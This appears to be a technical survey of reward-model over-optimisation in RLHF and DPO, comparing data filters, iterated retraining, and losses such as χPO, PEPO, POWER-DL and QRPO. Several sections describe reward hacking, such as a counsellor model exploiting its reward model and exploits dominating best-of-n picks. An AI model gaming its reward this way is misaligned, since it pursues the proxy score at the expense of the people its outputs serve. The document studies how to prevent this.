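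The filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others on held-out pairs but had higher "calibrated accuracy", which is the average of σ(Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The name is misleading because spreading the scores further apart can raise this average while making calibration worse. For example, if a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every gap has size 1, its calibrated accuracy is 59%. Doubling all its scores raises this to 65% without changing any ranking, but the model's confidence in its rankings rises from 73%, close to its true accuracy, to 88%.

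The size of the scores also affects reinforcement learning. With a fixed β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the language model moves further from its starting point. Some of the higher win rates could therefore come from stronger optimisation, unless the training code rescales the rewards.

The theoretical argument for the filter is also incomplete. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label per pair with the loss that many labels would give on average. For a pair with gap Δ, the squared difference between the two is

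(1 − σ(Δ))² · Δ²

This is zero at Δ = 0, rises to about 0.08 near Δ = 1.3 and falls to 0.02 at Δ = 3. By this measure, near-ties are harmless and the problem comes from medium-sized gaps. The practical reason to drop near-ties is that their labels are often wrong, which the GPT-4 comparison supports.

In an earlier technical report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that weak and strong preferences cause different problems. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and measured the strength of a preference as the average amount by which the models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. About a quarter of the pairs had negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher despite having trained on the opposite label.

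Next, they sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by strength and trained a separate reward model on each:

| Training pairs | Result on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Weakest 20% | Worse than chance |
| Next 20% | About chance |
| Middle 50% | Clearly better than chance |
| Strongest 10% | Good, but not the best |

The weakest pairs mostly had wrong labels. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 16% of the 500 weakest validation pairs, compared with 96% of the 500 strongest. Reversing the labels of the weakest training pairs made them useful. With the strongest pairs, training loss fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think the model was learning surface patterns that separate an obviously good response from an obviously bad one. Softer labels, which train the model to be less than fully certain, reduced this overfitting.

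Wang and colleagues keep the sign of the score difference, whereas Lin and colleagues ignore it. If the initial reward model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, suggesting that the label is wrong, Lin and colleagues' rule still counts the pair as a clear preference and keeps the label. Neither measure accounts for where the pair lies in the score range. Two excellent responses have a small score gap, and so do two poor ones, so a filter that removes pairs with small gaps removes most direct comparisons between good responses, which Zhang and colleagues want to add.

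### Adding close comparisons between good responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument mainly with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a prompt, such as whether a medical answer names the correct diagnosis. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric, then revised the criteria to distinguish between two responses. In the repeated version, each revision used the two highest-scoring candidates.

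The comparison responses were either "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" responses from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more diverse set came from 16 leading models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on each version of the rubrics. The two accuracy columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from a stronger or a weaker model. The last two columns cover medical questions. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

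| Pairs used to revise the rubric | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

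Ties count as errors, so accuracy below 50% is not necessarily worse than chance. The fairest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because using four pairs also means more rounds of revision. The great pair improved accuracy on stronger responses but not on weaker ones, and it produced a better language model.

Longer training runs give more direct evidence on over-optimisation. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics revised with a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics revised with four diverse pairs, the decline began much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but the medical and finance benchmarks showed the same pattern.

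These results don't carry over directly to ordinary reward models. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on medical prompts, with labels from GPT-4.1:

| Source of the responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training only on great responses gave the worst result. Using both sources raised the judge's win rate but left HealthBench unchanged, so the reward model may have learned features that raise the win rate without improving the answers. Gemini's responses differ from Qwen's in style as well as quality, so the test doesn't show what would happen with the best responses from the model being trained. A rubric avoids much of this problem because its criteria leave little room for style.

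A ceiling keeps top-scored responses out of the training pairs, which removes bad labels but doesn't supply the information the reward model needs. The argument for a ceiling is that the existing scorer is least reliable on these responses, so its labels for them may do more harm than good. Xiao and colleagues' results support the claim about reliability, since ArmoRM's scores seemed to become less informative near the top. But the new reward model will still give top responses some score, and without correct examples it has to extrapolate from lower-scored ones.

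More evidence supports including top responses with better labels, at least for rubrics. This requires a judge more reliable than the existing scorer, and a developer without one can't correct the errors by either method. In that case, it seems sensible to leave out pairs of two top-scored responses, whose labels are close to random, but to keep top responses paired with clearly worse ones. None of these researchers tested a ceiling on reward-model pairs while tracking gold reward, so the evidence for this advice is indirect.

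### Retraining on the language model's new outputs

A developer can find the responses that matter most by optimising the language model and collecting what it writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, note that Anthropic researchers adopted this approach in 2022 because their reward models had too little data on high-scoring responses. Each round repeats the classic procedure with new comparisons of the current language model's responses.

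Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they ran most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when each round restarted from the original language model. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the last reward model four times as much data. Using only the newest comparisons also improved greatly on the first round with the same amount of data, so the new responses must have helped.

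Continuing from the already optimised language model worked much worse than restarting. Once that model had over-optimised, a better reward model could not repair it, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, since averages can hide disagreement at high scores. In every round, the two distributions became more alike as the language model approached the responses in the reward model's data, then less alike at higher KL divergence. Each new reward model was reliable over a wider range, but the language model could still move outside that range.

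The gold model labelled every new comparison, so the experiment shows what retraining can do when the labels are right. The starting point was also very low, because the first round had only 1,000 comparisons, about half the number Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance.

A more realistic attempt was less successful. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. Proxy reward kept rising, but the score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39 near the end of training. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

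With help from another language model, Baldo and colleagues listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. They then built about 15,000 new pairs. Each rejected response showed at least one of these behaviours, while each chosen response showed none and had a proxy reward above the 75th percentile under the old reward model. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. A language model trained with the new reward model over-optimised in the same way, but mostly through different behaviours.

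The selection rule may be partly to blame. It required the chosen responses to score well under the old reward model, so the new pairs could reinforce any of that model's errors that weren't on the list. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' gold labels, these pairs could correct only errors that someone had already identified.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly, but this measure can be misleading, as two earlier examples show. In one, 1% of responses are exploits, and the scorer misjudges only pairs that contain one exploit and one ordinary response. Its accuracy on random pairs is therefore 98%, yet 87% of its best-of-200 picks are exploits. In the other, the scorer's errors are normally distributed with the same variance as true quality. Its accuracy is only 75%, but its best-of-200 picks are on average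 1.94 standard deviations better than an ordinary response.

Real reward models show smaller versions of this mismatch. In Pace and colleagues' experiment, adding pairs that matched the best of 64 responses with a random one lowered accuracy by 1.4 points but raised the win rate of best-of-64 picks by 1.8 points. When they repeated their method on new outputs after reinforcement learning, accuracy on human comparisons improved less, while the picks improved further.

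Wang and colleagues found that the reward models that scored best on the original validation set had partly learned its labelling errors. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL divergence jumped suddenly with these models but rose steadily with those trained on corrected or softened labels. A steady rise does not prove that the answers are better, but GPT-4 also judged the language models trained using corrected or softened labels to be less harmful.

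In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, retraining the reward model with 15,000 pairs aimed at known faults raised its test accuracy only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Test accuracy couldn't have revealed that the new model was still exploitable. Because accuracy hardly changed, the experiment doesn't show how a large improvement would affect exploitability. Gao and colleagues found that more training data reduced over-optimisation, so accuracy and robustness can improve together.

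A better test would use responses like those the reward model will score during optimisation. The developer could take best-of-n picks for increasing n, or outputs from successive training checkpoints, and have people compare them with ordinary responses. If the reward model's agreement with people falls as its scores rise, the score at which agreement starts to fall shows where to collect new labels.

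## Limits placed in the loss or the score instead of the data

A ceiling controls which responses appear in the training pairs, but a model trained with DPO can still exceed it. Several methods keep the pairs unchanged and modify the loss, or the score that the loss uses, so that the limit applies to the trained model. Some have a mathematical guarantee that holds only under certain conditions on where the responses and labels come from, and score-based selection can violate those conditions.

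### A heavier penalty on large changes

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty behind DPO is too weak. Let z be π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces it with

β(z + log z)

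and otherwise changes only one thing, a cap on the margin. With the extra z, the model can fit the same preference with a much smaller change. The table shows how much more probable a response must become before its implicit reward is one point above that of a response whose probability hasn't changed.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 8.8 times |
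| 0.05 | 490 million times | 18 times |

χPO limits how far training can raise a response's probability, but it lowers the probability of rejected responses almost as freely as DPO does. This is because z is small when a response becomes less probable, and log z then dominates.

The new formula comes from adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, to the KL divergence. Up to constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of z over the trained model's responses, whereas the KL divergence is the average of log z. Suppose training raises a response's probability from 0.1% to 50%. Then z = 500 for that response, which adds about 3 to the KL divergence but 250 to the average of z.

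The average of z is the coverage number C from the earlier analysis of best-of-N. If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, its average error on the trained model's responses is at most

√C · ε

With C = 250 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.79, so a modest KL divergence can hide a large possible error.

The guarantee for χPO compares the trained model with any other model π*. If C is the coverage number of π* and n the number of pairs, then up to a constant factor

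shortfall ≤ A·√(C/n) + β·C + A²/(β·n)

where A depends on the range of rewards and the variety of models the network can represent. The second term is the cost of holding the model back, and the third is the cost of letting it follow a faulty reward estimate. The best β balances the two and leaves a shortfall of order A·√(C/n). Standard DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered model that training could produce.

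The theorem describes how the shortfall shrinks with more data, but it doesn't guarantee that the shortfall is small. If rewards range from 0 to R, A contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β also depends on C, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from the data.

They illustrate DPO's weakness with four possible answers to one prompt. These are the values for a dataset of 1,000 pairs:

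| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| d | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

There is a 14% chance that neither b nor c appears in any pair. In that case, the data fit both columns of rewards equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. A model that always answers a would still earn 0.5. The next table shows what DPO and χPO earn if they solve their objectives exactly with the wrong rewards.

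| β | DPO: share of answer c | DPO: true reward | χPO: share of answer c | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | ~100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

DPO fails badly at small β, but at β = 0.15 it would still get a reward of 0.47. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt with a weak preference that is well represented in the data. A model can learn this preference only if β is small, so no single β works for both prompts. With both prompts, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

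Their main experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with those in the dataset, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
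| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is clearly more forgiving of a small β or a long run. However, the same β holds the model much closer to its reference under χPO than under DPO, so the rows don't compare equal amounts of freedom. If each method uses its best setting, the two are level within the margin of error. χPO also lost more than 8 points between one and four passes at β = 0.05, so it slowed the decline without preventing it.

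Huang and colleagues tested a softer version of the formula than the one in the theorem. In a 200-token summary, raising each token's probability by only about 1% multiplies the probability of the whole text by 8.8, so the ratio z varies enormously between texts. They found that this sometimes made training unstable. They tuned the formula for each setting, and in five of the six they appear to have replaced z with its fourth root. The theory gives a weaker guarantee for such versions.

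### A supervised loss as a safeguard

In 2024, three groups led by Liu, Cen and Fisch proposed adding a supervised loss to DPO, a combination known as DPO+SFT (for "supervised fine-tuning"). In its usual form, the loss is

L_DPO − η · mean of log π_θ(y_w | x)

where η sets the weight of the second term. The extra term penalises the model when its chosen responses become less probable, so it directly opposes the loss of probability that DPO often causes.

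The theory behind it is to choose the model that does best under the least favourable of all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well. This is hard to compute, so the three groups reversed the order, finding the least favourable reward function first and then the best model for it, which leads to the simple loss above. The two orders give the same answer if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. The set of reward functions that a neural network can represent is not generally convex.

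Huang and colleagues use their four-answer example to show how the method can fail. Answers b and c are equally probable under the reference model, so the supervised term has the same value for both sets of rewards and can't decide between them. If the candidates had also included the average of the two sets, which gives b and c a reward of 0.5 each, the method would have chosen it and favoured neither b nor c over a.

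The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but the extra loss can still help. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a similar term stopped the refusal rate from falling.

### Agreement between several models

χPO measures coverage by the reference model's probabilities, which assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Many public datasets contain responses from other models, whose probabilities the developer often can't obtain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a method called PEPO for this case. It splits the pairs into L separate subsets and trains one model on each, using a DPO loss that settles for slightly smaller margins. When PEPO generates text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, then rescales the results so that they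 sum to one.

Suppose there are two models and three possible responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 7% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 17.5% | 13% |

Response B owes most of its average to one model, perhaps because of a few misleading pairs in that model's subset, and PEPO nearly removes it. (The full method first puts the models on a common scale.)

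The guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison model, and the developer doesn't need to know the data distribution. But the theorem assumes a finite list of responses, and its bound grows in proportion to the length of that list. For a language model, the list contains every possible text, so the bound is too large to be useful. The theorem also requires 32 models for one prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5% risk of failure, whereas a simulation with 20 responses worked best with three.

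PEPO was tested on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged each trained model against the model it was trained from. The table gives win rates at each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so PEPO's lead is clear on this benchmark, though each result comes from a single training run. Over several epochs, DPO's win rate rose and then fell sharply, while the win rate of PEPO with two or three models rose and levelled off. Part of this difference may come from shorter training, because each PEPO model trained on only a half or a third of the pairs and so took fewer steps per epoch. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not solve the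 problem, because the win rate peaked at a different point.

Generation also takes more compute. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution meant rejecting most candidate responses, and one evaluation took about 80 hours. The experiments therefore combined the models one token at a time, which cut the time to just over an hour but still required running every model for each token.

### Pairs with little data behind them

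Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two errors that arise when a response appears in few pairs. In the first, a poor response looks good by chance, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If its true reward is one point below that of the other response, it still has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison under the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, a good response looks poor by chance, and training makes the model less likely to produce it, which can damage a model that was already good.

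They construct examples with three possible responses in which one unlucky comparison is enough to cause each error. DPO and several of its variants then have at least a 10% chance of falling well short of the best model, however many other pairs the dataset contains. χPO fails too unless β is fairly large. Its guarantee doesn't cover these examples because their pairs don't come from the reference model.

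Against the first error, they propose a loss called POWER. It combines the worst-case reasoning behind DPO+SFT with a preference for varied output. In its practical form, the margin is

β(log π_θ(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l | x)/|y_l| + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The loss also includes a supervised term on the chosen response, again divided by length. There is no reference model, so POWER doesn't penalise a well-supported response merely because the starting model rarely produced it.

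For the second error, they add "dynamic labels", and the combined method is called POWER-DL. Each pair's label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded preference, and gradually moves to the value at which the pair no longer changes the model. Let d be the model's preference for the recorded winner, on a scale where σ(d) is the probability that it wins. In the simplest case, where the same response always wins, each training step changes d and the label l by

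change in d = α · μ · (l − σ(d))

change in l = γ · (σ(d) − l)

where μ is the pair's share of the data and α and γ are step sizes. If the pair is common, d moves quickly and the model learns the preference before the label has moved far. If it is rare, the label gives way first. With γ at a thousandth of α and a model that starts undecided, a pair that makes up 10% of the data ends with a predicted probability of 97%. A pair that makes up 0.1% ends at 60%, and one that makes up 0.01% at 51%. With fixed labels, all three would approach 100%.

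In real preference data, almost every pair occurs exactly once, so μ can't distinguish them. How quickly the model learns a pair from similar pairs probably matters instead. A preference that conflicts with the rest of the data would lose influence, much as it does under Ko and colleagues' selection rule. But if a scorer overrates the same feature in thousands of pairs, the model will learn that feature quickly and the labels will hardly change.

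Rashidinejad and Tian compared these losses on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Two of the four datasets contained existing responses, mostly from other models. For the other two, they sampled five or ten responses per prompt from the starting model and paired the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

| Loss | HelpSteer2, existing | UltraFeedback, existing | HelpSteer2, own samples | UltraFeedback, own samples |
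|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.0 | 4.8 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 23.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing responses and about as well or slightly better on the model's own samples, which fits its assumption about where the data come from. POWER-DL had the highest win rate on every dataset, and dynamic labels accounted for 2.0 to 3.6 points of it. SimPO is the fairest comparison, because it also uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, and POWER-DL beat it by 2.6 to 6.2 points. It also largely preserved the models' grade-school mathematics scores, whereas SimPO lowered one of them by almost 14 points. Rashidinejad and Tian treat such losses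 as signs of reward hacking, but they did not report proxy and gold reward over the course of training.

### Ranks in place of scores

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) changes the score. Its method, QRPO, replaces a response's proxy reward with its quantile u, estimated by scoring a set of responses from the reference model. A response that scores higher than all of them gets a value close to 1, regardless of the margin.

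This also solves the problem that led DPO to use pairs. The constant Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's responses, and rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average has an exact value:

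Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

QRPO can therefore train on single responses, using the squared error

(u − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))²

Every response now has a finite target for how much its probability should change. At β = 0.1, the top response should become 10 times as probable, one at the 90th percentile 3.7 times as probable, and one at the median about a fifteenth as probable. For small β, the largest factor is about 1/β, so a model that meets its targets has the same worst-case bound on harm as a quantilizer with q = β. It also avoids DPO's overshoot. In the earlier example where exploits fill the top 1% of the scores, exploits make up 9.5% of this model's responses, compared with 34% for DPO trained at the same β on best-of-five responses against random ones.

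However, QRPO doesn't correct the ranking. The exploits still have the highest quantile positions, so their share grows as β shrinks, reaching 39% at β = 0.02.

Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LeetCode problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. QRPO raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 22.3% for SimPO. The lead over DPO is only about one and a half standard errors. Passing tests is also close to the real goal, so the experiment provides little evidence of how QRPO performs with a faulty scorer. On chat tasks, they report that QRPO and REBEL, another method that trains on reward values instead of preferences, showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO.

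### Data limits and loss limits compared

A ceiling or floor needs only a pool of scored responses, works with any loss and leaves the training code unchanged. The other methods aim to control the trained model, but each requires something the developer may not have.

| Method | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling or floor | Which responses enter the pairs | Knowing where in the range the scores go wrong |
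| χPO | How far any response's probability can rise | Pairs sampled from the reference model |
| DPO+SFT | How far chosen responses can fall | A convex set of reward functions |
| PEPO | Preferences that only some of the data support | Several models at generation time |
| POWER-DL | The influence of poorly supported pairs | Data that cover a good model |
| QRPO | The effect of a score's size | Many scored reference responses, correctly ranked |

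The guarantees for χPO, DPO+SFT, PEPO and POWER all concern the reward that produced the labels. If people labelled the pairs, that is roughly the reward the developer cares about. If a reward model labelled them, it is the proxy reward, and even a perfect guarantee would only ensure that the proxy rates the trained model highly. The theorems protect against errors from having too few comparisons, but not against a scorer that makes the same mistake every time, which is the error a ceiling is meant to exclude. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between these two kinds of error to future work.

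Score-based selection also breaks the theorems' technical assumptions. The theorems assume that labels are noisy, so that the worse response sometimes wins, but in score-selected pairs the higher score always wins. χPO also assumes that both responses are ordinary samples from the reference model. A ceiling excludes the highest-scoring responses from the pairs, but χPO still counts them as covered because the reference model produces them, so adding a ceiling could weaken χPO's guarantee. PEPO measures coverage by the data themselves, so it suits selected pairs better in this respect.

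χPO and QRPO still give some protection against a faulty scorer, because they limit how much more probable any response can become. As with a quantilizer, this limits the harm whichever responses the scorer overrates, provided training comes close to the intended solution. Statistical rejection sampling softens selection in a similar way, but only in the data.

The experiments with χPO, PEPO and POWER-DL each compared losses without varying how the pairs were selected, so they don't show whether a floor or a better loss helps more. Comparing results across papers doesn't settle this. Xiao and colleagues report a win rate of 48.1% for DPO with a floor, close to POWER-DL's 49.0% with the same starting model, prompts and scorer. But they measured 23.8% for that model before training, while Rashidinejad and Tian measured 33.4%, so the evaluations must have differed. A fair test would train DPO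 and one of its rivals on the same pool of responses, each with and without the limits on selection, and track a separate gold reward throughout.

QRPO makes it simple to combine the two approaches. Its formula still gives an exact value for Z when the developer reshapes the quantile reward, for example by setting it to zero above the 98th percentile. Responses above that percentile would then have a low target probability, and the developer could include them in the training data to train the model towards that target. The developer would still need to know that the scores are unreliable in that range.
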